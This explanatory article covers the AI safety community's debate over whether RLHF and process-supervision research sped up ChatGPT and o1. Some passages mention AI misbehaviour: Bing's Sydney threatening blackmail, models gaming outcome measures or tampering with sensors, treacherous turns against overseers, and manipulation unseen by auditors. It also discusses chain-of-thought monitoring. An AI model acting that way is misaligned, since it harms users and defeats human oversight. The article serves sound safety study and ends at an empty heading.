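# Did AI safety research on reasoning speed up models like o1? The debate in the AI safety community

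## What o1 is, and the charge that safety research speeds up AI

o1 is a language model that OpenAI released in September 2024, after training it to reason at length before it answers. Researchers worried about dangerous AI had earlier promoted some of the techniques closest to it, such as grading a model's reasoning step by step or having it reason in readable text, as ways to make AI safer. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where much of the AI safety community argues in public, critics charged that such research had helped to build a more capable and so more dangerous kind of AI, and to build it sooner.

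### Training a model to reason

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a large amount of human writing. If a user asks it to show its working on a hard problem, the model writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, instead of answering immediately. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the answer can build on this reasoning, and on hard problems it is more often correct. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of this "think step by step" trick, which he traced to a May 2022 paper.

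OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write better chains of thought, which goes further than asking a model for one. The developer gives the model a problem and collects many attempts at it. A person, a program that checks the answer against a key, or a reward model (a second model trained to score outputs) then scores each attempt. The training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats with new problems. Nobody has to show the model what good reasoning looks like, because training strengthens whatever habits appear in the high-scoring attempts. The habits the model learns therefore depend a good deal on how the attempts are scored.

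Suppose the problem is this: a crate holds 64 eggs and 16 of them are brown; what fraction is brown, in lowest terms? The model writes:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom, so strike both out.
3. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, but the second step is nonsense. (On 12/24, striking out the 2s gives 1/4, when the true answer is 1/2.) Under outcome supervision, the feedback depends only on the final result, so this attempt earns full marks and training makes striking out digits more likely next time. Under process supervision, the grader marks each step, so the second step fails and training makes it less likely, even though the answer is right. A reward model can give either kind of feedback. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Process supervision takes more labour, since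 somebody has to judge every step or train a model that can.

Safety researchers had their own reason to care about the difference: a model graded only on results may learn to get them by means its overseers would reject if they saw them. A related proposal, process-based RL, extends the idea beyond arithmetic to actions. The overseer's judgment of an action sets the reward, whatever the action leads to.

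### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI announced o1, a model it has since deprecated, on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which is the company's main public description of the model. OpenAI trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. The model's performance rose smoothly with the computing power used for that training, and also with the time it spent reasoning about each question after training. Language models of this type are now called reasoning models.

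o1 did much better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, on problems with checkable answers. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when it ranked 1,000 attempts with what it called a learned scoring function. Human raters preferred o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released to the public, to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural language tasks.

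OpenAI said the new method also improved safety. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview scored 0.84. The company credited the model's ability to reason about safety rules before replying, and repeated this in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI also hoped that overseers could one day read the chain of thought for signs that a model was manipulating its user.

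Users could not read o1's original chain of thought and saw only a summary written by a model. OpenAI said it hid the original to improve user experience, protect its competitive advantage and keep monitoring possible. It argued that monitoring works only if nobody trains the chain of thought to comply with policy. That is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same announcement, where OpenAI wrote about integrating its policies for model behaviour into the chain of thought. Perhaps it taught the model to reason about the rules but did not grade the reasoning for obedience to them.

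OpenAI did not disclose how large the model was, which problems it practised on, or whether the training graded steps or only final answers. The last omission matters most for the charge against safety research, because it means the announcement leaves open whether OpenAI used process supervision to build o1 at all. The learned scoring function shows that OpenAI had some kind of reward model for choosing among finished attempts, but not whether that model scored individual steps or had any part in training o1.

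### The norm against capabilities externalities

The charge is older than o1. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and posts on the Alignment Forum as Dan H, gave it a systematic form in 2022 in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts with Thomas Woodside. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to people outside the activity that causes it. A capabilities externality is the side effect by which safety research makes AI systems more capable or brings powerful AI sooner. Hendrycks and Woodside meant general capabilities, including prediction, efficiency, planning and reasoning, rather than skill in a narrow application such as climate modelling.

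Hendrycks and Woodside worried that safety and capability often rise together, so a researcher can report progress on safety after only making a better model. For example, image classifiers that do better on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, also tend to do better at anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike those they were trained on. Researchers can therefore improve the safety measure just by improving accuracy. But if the trend continues, even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88% on detection. Getting beyond that requires methods that raise detection above the trend. They wanted safety researchers to find such methods, and to measure both detection and accuracy to show that they work. They thought more than a dozen lines of research could do this with little effect on capabilities. Training models on human preferences mostly failed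 their test, because people prefer smarter models.

In January 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, challenged this advice in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his interviewer that work on capabilities and work on alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what its designers intend) are "almost the same thing", since progress on each had helped the other. Christiano rejected that inference. He argued that safety depends on how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner does not help. But he agreed with Altman that much of what helps safety also makes AI more useful. His examples were robustness and RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people,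 or a model of their judgments, rate highly. He thought that avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays.

Hendrycks answered that researchers would not have to give up so much. Most work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) does not change general capabilities, and he believed the same of work on transparency, honesty and the detection of hidden backdoors. He granted that the underlying goal is a better balance of safety against capabilities. But he thought it wiser to adopt minimal externalities as a rule, because researchers who weigh the balance case by case do so under great uncertainty, with competitors and incentives all pushing them towards the same answer.

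Christiano doubted that the topics on the approved list were as harmless as they looked. Companies can't use AI in many products because it is unreliable and confidently states falsehoods, so robustness or honesty research that works in practice will make AI more valuable. Hendrycks replied that commercial value is different from general capability. He said that robust training lowers accuracy on ImageNet, and he could not name a leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. His distinction is clear enough, but it is hard to reconcile with his own main example of harm, which was that OpenAI's alignment team had hastened ChatGPT and so drawn billions of dollars into the field. That harm came about through commercial value, and if investment is the danger, the list of harmless topics is much shorter.

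They also disagreed about arithmetic. Christiano thought it a mistake to judge research by its ratio of safety to capabilities, and proposed instead something like

value = (safety progress) − X × (acceleration of AI timelines),

where X is the amount of safety progress that one unit of acceleration cancels. Compare a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration with a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. Judged by the ratio, the clean project always wins. By Christiano's formula it is worth 1 and its rival 10 − X, so the rival is better whenever X is below 9.

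Christiano also thought the acceleration was small. If a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra tenth working directly on capabilities might add only about 3%, because adding researchers has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. He called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case. That caution is warranted because the estimate is an average, and a single influential technique might speed up progress far more.

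### Soares's argument from serial time

The size of X depends on how much harm a lost year does. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, argued that losing a year can mean losing everything. He was criticizing researchers who say their work is good on balance because it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities.

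Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people would finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces. These are serial, meaning every stage builds on the one before, so adding people does not speed them up.

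Now suppose AGI is 26 years away. The four long pieces take 25 years each, but they can run at the same time, and there is also enough time for the 900 person-years of parallel work. Then someone proposes a project that would complete all the parallel work but bring AGI two years closer. This would leave only 24 years for the long pieces, so alignment would fail, even though the project would complete nine-tenths of the total person-years and use up only a thirteenth of the remaining time.

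So the labour saved can be a kind that was never scarce. How worrying this is depends on when AGI would arrive. In this model, losing two years does no harm if AGI is 40 years away, and if it is 15 years away, nobody would finish the long pieces anyway. Someone unsure of the date should measure the harm of losing two years by the probability that AGI would otherwise have come between 25 and 27 years from now. That probability may matter a great deal when human survival is at stake, but it should be weighed against the chance that the parallel work would not get done without the project.

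A more basic objection is that Soares assumes the split between 900 and 100. He offered the figures as a toy example and said his real picture was more complicated. He argued that a large part of the work is serial by appealing to the history of science, where general relativity or Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry took someone years of solitary work, and where a field may need a new generation to get past its bad concepts. These examples from theory carry over to alignment if alignment is waiting for concepts of that kind. Someone who sees alignment as engineering, where one tests methods on real models and repairs what breaks, would move most of the 100 into the 900, which would leave little of the argument. They might add that the last years before AGI will be the most productive, with more money, more researchers and real systems to study. Soares anticipated this reply and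 wrote that all of this adds researcher-years, while the serial work needs calendar years.

He did not conclude that researchers should avoid everything that might advance capabilities. He was less troubled by theoretical work that advanced them, because he expected its serial progress to make up for the lost time. He also argued that unusual research seldom shortens timelines but may shorten them a lot when it does, whereas someone else will probably come up with a mainstream idea a few months or years later.

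### Three questions for each case

Whether a particular piece of safety research did harm depends on three further questions, because the norm and the model are not enough to settle it. The same three questions apply to RLHF, process supervision and research on chains of thought.

One question is whether the research fed into the product. A resemblance between a safety paper and a later model is weak evidence of this, because a company can arrive at the same method independently. Better evidence would be a developer's own account of what it used, or the same people and tools turning up in both projects. OpenAI's account of o1 is incomplete because it has not described the reward.

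Another is counterfactual impact, the difference the work made compared with what would have happened without it. Christiano's defence of RLHF, which *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* criticises, rests partly on the claim that others would have done it anyway. In a comment in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, Hendrycks argued that capabilities researchers will take up methods for training superhuman models as soon as the problem becomes tractable, so alignment researchers don't need to work on them now. If he is right, alignment researchers who work on them anyway add little to safety, but may not speed the methods up much either.

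The last question is what safety gained from the research that it would otherwise have lacked. OpenAI's jailbreak scores are some evidence of a gain, since o1-preview resisted misuse better than GPT-4o. By Christiano's standard, though, o1-preview should be compared with an equally capable model trained in some other way, and GPT-4o was less capable.

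## RLHF and ChatGPT, the earlier case

Unlike with o1, there is little doubt that safety research contributed to ChatGPT, through RLHF. Paul Christiano recounted the method's history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of his 2017–2020 work on it, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered testing it with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use human feedback from the start. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team that applied the method to language models and finished its first such project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and they refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of them, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, began putting it into OpenAI's products.

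John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that his team had used reinforcement learning to train it. The argument was therefore about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, whether someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, and whether the safety benefits were large enough to justify that contribution.

### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it towards the actions they rate highly. He expected problems with this, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers (a "treacherous turn"). His proposed remedies included iterated amplification, in which people use AI helpers to supervise tasks too hard for them alone. But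 these remedies also require training on expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought any such training was impractical. They therefore had no reason to care about the deeper problems of a method they never expected to use. He worked on RLHF to get the basic method working so that people would start addressing those problems.

He claimed several benefits for safety. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A working system also lets researchers produce realistic failures, such as a weak model that learns to mislead a weak overseer, and test remedies. Without one, they can only describe hypothetical failures to sceptical colleagues. He also thought that building things teaches people which plans are too complicated to work. A safety community that avoided all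 commercially useful work might do no engineering, and then be unable to carry out its own proposals.

A commenter compared deliberately producing failures to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano replied that a weak model overpowering a weak overseer threatens nobody. He took the comparison more seriously for experiments that train models towards dangerous skills, and wanted outside oversight of those.

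Christiano himself commented that most of the work meant to follow RLHF did not go well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting at the size of Curie, a smaller model in the GPT-3 family, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of the RLHF work, and it considerably weakens the claim that starting early was valuable.

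### How much time did ChatGPT cost?

Christiano's main reply to the charge of acceleration was that RLHF made little difference to anybody's revenue. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but by then many people would have had reason to develop it. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he likened to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He expected the delay to be partly offset by an overhang, unused potential that makes later progress more abrupt.

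In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made a "wild" guess at how much he had accelerated AI. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had probably put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

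He did not think that even a week of acceleration would have done much harm, because so little work to reduce AI risk was going on in 2018. His reasoning seems to be that if the public awakening to AI and everything after it came a week earlier, the time between the awakening and AGI would stay the same, and safety work would lose only a week from the period before the awakening, when little was being done. Somebody who accepts Soares's argument about serial time would still count that week as a loss.

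Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the claim about revenue was plainly wrong. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed a commercial bottleneck, as he had been warning for two years. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

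Christiano found this unreasonable and asked how it fitted into the total. Habryka's answer went in steps:

- Total AI investment in 2023 was perhaps $200–500 billion.
- It could vary by about 50% from year to year, depending on market conditions and products.
- About half of that variation depended on which products took off, which makes 25% of the total, or $50–125 billion.
- ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20% of the product-dependent part, which did not seem much for the most successful AI product so far.

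Under Habryka's broad definition of AI investment, the same $10 billion is 2–5% of the total. Christiano had not realised the definition was so broad, and was probably happy to agree with 2–5%. Another commenter thought the total was too high and guessed that the figure for the major companies was nearer $50 billion. A smaller total would help Habryka's case, because ChatGPT's share of it would be larger.

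Christiano also withdrew part of an earlier objection. He had complained that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, so might GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other things, until the credits far exceed the variation to be explained. But the total variance is the sum of the variances of independent causes, not of their effect sizes. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. Its variance, counting in billions, is 100² = 10,000. A cause that moves investment by $10 billion in either direction contributes 10² = 100, so there is room for a hundred such causes, rather than the ten you would get by adding effect sizes. By this rule, if $50–125 billion is a standard deviation, ChatGPT needs to explain only 0.6–4% of the variance, so Habryka's claim is more modest than his own figure of 8–20% makes it look.

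Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI closer by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI closer by 1–4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8–16 weeks.

Most of that gap comes from a view about where the money goes. Habryka expected the investment that ChatGPT attracted to aim at AGI much more directly than the average dollar spent on AI, and he multiplied its effect by three to five. Applied to Christiano's 1–4 weeks, the multiplier gives 3–20 weeks, which already covers Habryka's range. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies a great deal. Microsoft and Google struck him as less careful than the leading AGI labs, and he expected regulation to be much harder with both of them committed to AI. (Someone replied that large companies often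 welcome rules that weigh more heavily on smaller rivals.)

These estimates are for the effect of ChatGPT's release, and RLHF is responsible for only part of that effect. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit, which by his figures is 4–8 weeks or more. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of dialogue instead of using RLHF. If so, RLHF accounts for only a small part of his 1–4 weeks.

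### Would supervised fine-tuning have done as well?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. Two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022 allow a rough comparison between it and RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which 003 was only modestly better. A commenter who used the models most days had noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. The big improvement is hard to interpret because 002 also had a newer base model.

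A more serious flaw in the comparison is that 002 was apparently also trained using human ratings. OpenAI seems to have had a model write answers, asked reviewers to rate them, and fine-tuned on the highest-rated ones. The commenters disagreed about whether this was reinforcement learning. The small difference between 002 and 003 suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered little, but it doesn't show how well a product would have done without human ratings. Learning from those ratings was the larger part of what safety researchers had been promoting.

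Average quality on ordinary tasks also may not determine whether a company can release a chatbot. One commenter guessed that the two methods' good answers are about equally good, and that the methods differ more in how well they prevent bad ones. Habryka thought that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because they said controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers finer control over this. Christiano blamed the earlier failures on the underlying models, which were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

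Christiano thought the interface mattered much more than RLHF, because ChatGPT reached ordinary users directly, was easy to access, and showed them several years of progress they had not noticed. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, agreed that the excitement was mostly about a free and convenient chat window. But another commenter, who had been unimpressed when trying to get interesting dialogue out of 002, found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. Since 003 appeared only days before ChatGPT, the public got the better model and the better interface almost together, so we cannot tell from ChatGPT's popularity which of them caused it.

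Schulman, who was in a better position to know, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that outsiders could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 without reinforcement learning. They would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own outputs, rather than one round of training on human-written examples. He said this process looks a bit more like reinforcement learning and would have been "non-trivial". He also thought that a chat wrapper around an instruction-following model OpenAI had already trained with reinforcement learning would have come decently close, although that model was less accurate about facts and about its own limits.

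This supports Christiano on the main point, that a substitute for RLHF existed. It also partly supports Habryka, because a substitute that needs several rounds of human correction takes time and money to build, and a company that did not already believe in training on human feedback might not have built one.

### Sydney as a natural experiment

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Users found out that its internal name was Sydney and that it could behave very strangely. A column in Communications of the ACM listed declarations of love, blackmail and encouragement to divorce, and noted that ChatGPT tended not to do such things unless users tricked it. Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, passed on the writer Gwern Branwen's explanation that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI without the RLHF that went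 into ChatGPT, and had rushed it out to get ahead of Google.

Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4. It is reasonable to infer that Sydney had little or no RLHF, because Microsoft's most detailed account of the training described fine-tuning and classifiers but did not mention RLHF, which would have been the hardest part.

Habryka argued that if Branwen was right, Sydney was a product made with the next best method after RLHF, and it was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to repair it. The obvious objection is that Microsoft had done a poor job. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, unlike 002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA, both of which had been through supervised training without reinforcement learning against a reward model. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text online for it to find. Habryka granted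 that bad data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

Schulman's interview gives another reason for doubt. He recalled that OpenAI's own first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, which used the company's full reinforcement-learning set-up, were also unreliable and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". Some of Sydney's behaviour may therefore have come from an early GPT-4 that nobody yet knew how to handle, with or without RLHF. The episode shows that a badly trained chatbot can embarrass a large company, but it is a weak test of RLHF against careful supervised fine-tuning, because the base model, the data, the time available and the search function also differed.

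### Neutral or harmful?

Christiano thought RLHF would have been developed anyway. In ChatGPT's case, he pointed to Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano believed Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good regardless. Schulman's account confirms that he and his team changed direction after GPT-3. Habryka was unconvinced, since Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided working on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. As evidence, he wanted examples of RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano. The only team he knew of outside OpenAI was at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

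Habryka also cited the long wait between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, during which nobody else built an RLHF pipeline. He put the wait at a year and a half, though it was closer to two and a half years. But GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, finished training only at the beginning of 2022, so a competitor with an equally good base model would have had less than a year to build an RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT came out.

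Another commenter argued that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because of its side effects on AI capabilities. Christiano disagreed with both claims. He replied that doing something sooner or differently has effects even if somebody would have done it eventually. Otherwise, scaling up language models would also be neutral, since people wanted to do that for many reasons. And if nobody else would have done the work, he argued, its harm would still have to be weighed against its benefits.

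The reasoning is valid, but it limits how much he can rely on the argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway, because if the timing matters for the benefits, it also matters for the harm. He then has to argue that safety gained more from having RLHF early than it lost from having commercial chatbots early, even though he had conceded that most of the follow-up work had to wait for bigger models. He can still argue that the work provided practical experience and that RLHF was cleaner and more flexible than the hacks companies might otherwise have settled on, and he believed the acceleration was very small. He thought there was a stronger case against safety researchers helping to train language models at all, which the debate over RLHF leaves out.

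### Do small accelerations compound?

Conjecture, an AI safety company, disputed the belief that the acceleration was small. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, posted on 15 February 2023 by Andrea Miotti and a co-author who posts as "remember", argued that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, under little commercial pressure. An idea that looks obvious to one researcher may therefore go unused for years. The post also argued that progress grows exponentially for a while, so a small early push has large effects later, and that if every alignment researcher excused their own acceleration as marginal, the total would quickly add up.

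Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that their exponential model does not support the point about early pushes. Let capabilities C grow as

dC/dt = kC,

and suppose one discovery multiplies C by 1 + g. It brings any later threshold closer by ln(1 + g)/k, which is just the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. If capabilities double every year, a 1% gain saves about five days, whether it comes ten years before the threshold or one. The absolute difference in capabilities keeps growing, but the time saved does not. In fact the saving equals the field's own catching-up time under any growth law in which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

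But if a discovery permanently raises k by 1% with 20 years to go, the threshold arrives about ten weeks sooner. This is closer to what Habryka feared from ChatGPT, which brought in new companies and money as well as a better product. The difference between lasting and temporary increases also helps explain why Christiano estimated one or two weeks for a general rise in investment, but less than a week for a rise that lasts a single year. So the objection in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* is strong against research that changes how fast the whole field moves, but much weaker against research that only delivers a good method early.

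Miotti and his co-author wanted overwhelming evidence before anybody advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment, because money and prestige push people towards convenient arguments. Shah answered that this did not match his experience of alignment researchers. Many of them, he said, feel uncomfortable about contributing to the danger, and their friends think better of them for working on safety.

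### Nielsen's criticism

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Michael Nielsen (2023) admired Christiano's honesty but thought he was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems. (Christiano wrote his footnote about the few days partly in response to Nielsen and Habryka.) Nielsen thought practical alignment work in general speeds AI up, because it makes AI systems more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on their inside pages. He compared alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

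The comparison with Tay shows that a successful chatbot needs some training in how to behave, but not that the training had to be RLHF or had to come from people worried about safety. Christiano's defence rested on those two points. A company hoping to sell a chatbot has good reason to stop it from behaving like Tay. Nielsen's argument is stronger when applied to practical alignment work as a whole. Any method that makes a model behave better also makes it easier to sell, so no alternative method would avoid the problem.

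Nielsen did not conclude that researchers should stop. He argued that people find out most quickly that they are wrong by working on real systems, and that humanity may have no chance of building safe AI without such work. But if a bad outcome is almost certain anyway, the same work brings it closer for little or no gain. He called this the alignment dilemma and said he was "genuinely torn".

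## Process supervision and the making of o1

### The case for judging the steps

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. It is harder to establish whether the company used process supervision to train o1, because it did not disclose whether it graded the model's reasoning step by step. Safety researchers had been asking developers to use process supervision.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in 2022 by the non-profit Ought, is an early explanation of why the organisation was committed to process supervision. It argues that training on outcomes relies on a measure of success, and no measure fully separates what is good from what only seems good. A capable enough system may find it easier to tamper with the measure, for instance by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, than to do the job. Ought wanted developers to break long tasks into short ones that people understand, and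 to judge each by whether it makes sense. In a literature review, the short tasks might be to search for papers, check whether each one reports a randomised trial, and discard those with a high risk of bias.

Ought also thought the method would make AI more useful. Nobody can train a model on the results of thirty-year forecasts yet, but people can already judge the reasoning behind them. Ought hoped this would let AI help with policy and alignment research. It also feared that developers who built their systems around outcomes would find it hard to go back. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had already replaced more structured ones. The better process-based systems performed, the less pressure developers would face to abandon them. Making the method competitive was therefore part of the safety plan from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's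 norm against capabilities externalities.

Anthropic took a similar view in its 2023 Core Views on AI safety. It compared process supervision to learning from a coach who corrects your technique, rather than by trying things until something works. It thought the method might be the most promising way to train safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level.

### What the mathematics experiments tested

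Mathematics was convenient for comparing the two kinds of supervision because a program can check the answers and a person can check the working. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection. The team included Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked on RLHF at OpenAI. They counted both wrong final answers and "trace errors", which are correct answers reached through at least one faulty step, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

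One model learned only from final answers, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. When a reward model chose among each model's samples, the first got 16.6% of final answers wrong and the second got 14.8% wrong. Their trace error rates differed much more, at 12.4% and 4.4%. Checking answers alone would have missed most of the difference between the two models, as the safety argument predicts.

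DeepMind's experiments included a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes many attempts, a selection rule picks the good ones, and the model trains on those. Selecting attempts with an outcome reward model instead of a final-answer check reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Although this reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, its scores agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with those labels. Step labels may therefore be less necessary than they seem, at least on easy problems. The lowest trace error, 3.4%, came from a model that combined human-written solutions with an outcome reward model. The process-supervised version had a trace error of 3.8%, but human graders disagreed too often for this small difference to mean much.

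OpenAI released a larger comparison in May 2023, with harder problems and a stronger model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, worked with MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students. They proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4 to write its solutions one step to a line.
2. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that their current reward model found convincing, since those had the most to teach it.
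3. They trained a process reward model to predict whether each step was correct, and multiplied its probabilities together to score a whole solution.
4. For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions. The reward model picked the one with the highest score, and a program checked its final answer.

If the reward model gave the three steps of the egg problem probabilities of 0.99, 0.02 and 0.9, the one bad step would lower the solution's score to about 0.018, even though its answer is correct.

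Lightman and colleagues compared this with an outcome reward model and with majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model. They also tested all three on 234 questions from recent school exams and mathematics contests, this time with 100 solutions per question.

| How the answer was chosen | MATH subset | Recent exams |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
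| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. To correct for this, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision still did better. Part of its lead came from solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which a check on final answers wrongly marks as good. But process supervision stayed ahead even after the researchers removed those errors from the outcome labels, perhaps because it also shows where a mistake is.

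The important limitation for o1 is that Lightman and colleagues only ranked samples from the model that wrote the solutions and did not train it by reinforcement learning. They called reinforcement learning "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out. In a talk that July, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) still described using the labels to train better problem-solvers as an open question. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), was less careful. It described a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds much more like the later accounts of o1 than like what the researchers did.

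### A negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. OpenAI argued that process supervision had a negative tax in mathematics, because it was safer and worked better. Companies under pressure to release the most capable model would have a reason to adopt it. OpenAI added that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

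On LessWrong, one commenter who had read only the announcement wondered how much "alignment washing" was going on, and what an unaligned chain of thought would even look like in a math problem. Another objected that the experiments measured capability and that the case for safety rested only on analogy. A third was sarcastically "shocked" that better data from more labor-intensive human feedback had given better results.

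The second commenter was right about the headline result, which counts correct final answers. DeepMind's trace errors are closer to a safety measurement, since they show where a model got the approved result in a way its overseers would reject, but a bad step in a school problem is still very different from deceiving an overseer. A negative tax should also worry anyone concerned about capabilities externalities, because if the safer method makes models reason better, persuading more labs to use it also advances capabilities. Christiano would presumably reply that a safety method can only protect people if it is used.

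The tax also excludes the cost of the labels. Lightman said they were so expensive that his team could run the full-size experiment only once. The team had recruited mathematics and physics PhD students to do the labeling, and harder problems would require people with even rarer skills.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, argued in 2023 that for powerful systems the alignment tax would be very large and possibly infinite. He was discussing Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, a form of process-based RL. The AI thinks in isolation and then proposes an action, such as sending a particular email. Auditors rate some of these proposals before anybody carries them out, and the AI learns only from their ratings. If an email gets results by manipulating its reader in a way the auditors missed, training doesn't reward the AI for those results, so it doesn't learn to manipulate people more.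 Byrnes agreed that the scheme would deal with this problem, but feared that an AGI trained this way might be unable to do anything of significance. He based this on his own view of how AGI will work, and warned that it might not apply to language models.

Byrnes and OpenAI could both be right, because OpenAI's result comes from math, where an expert can usually tell whether a step is correct by reading it. Often nobody can tell whether a business plan is good until someone has tried it. An AI that never learns from outcomes is limited by how well its auditors can predict them, which hardly matters in math but does matter for business plans.

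### The MathGen team and o1

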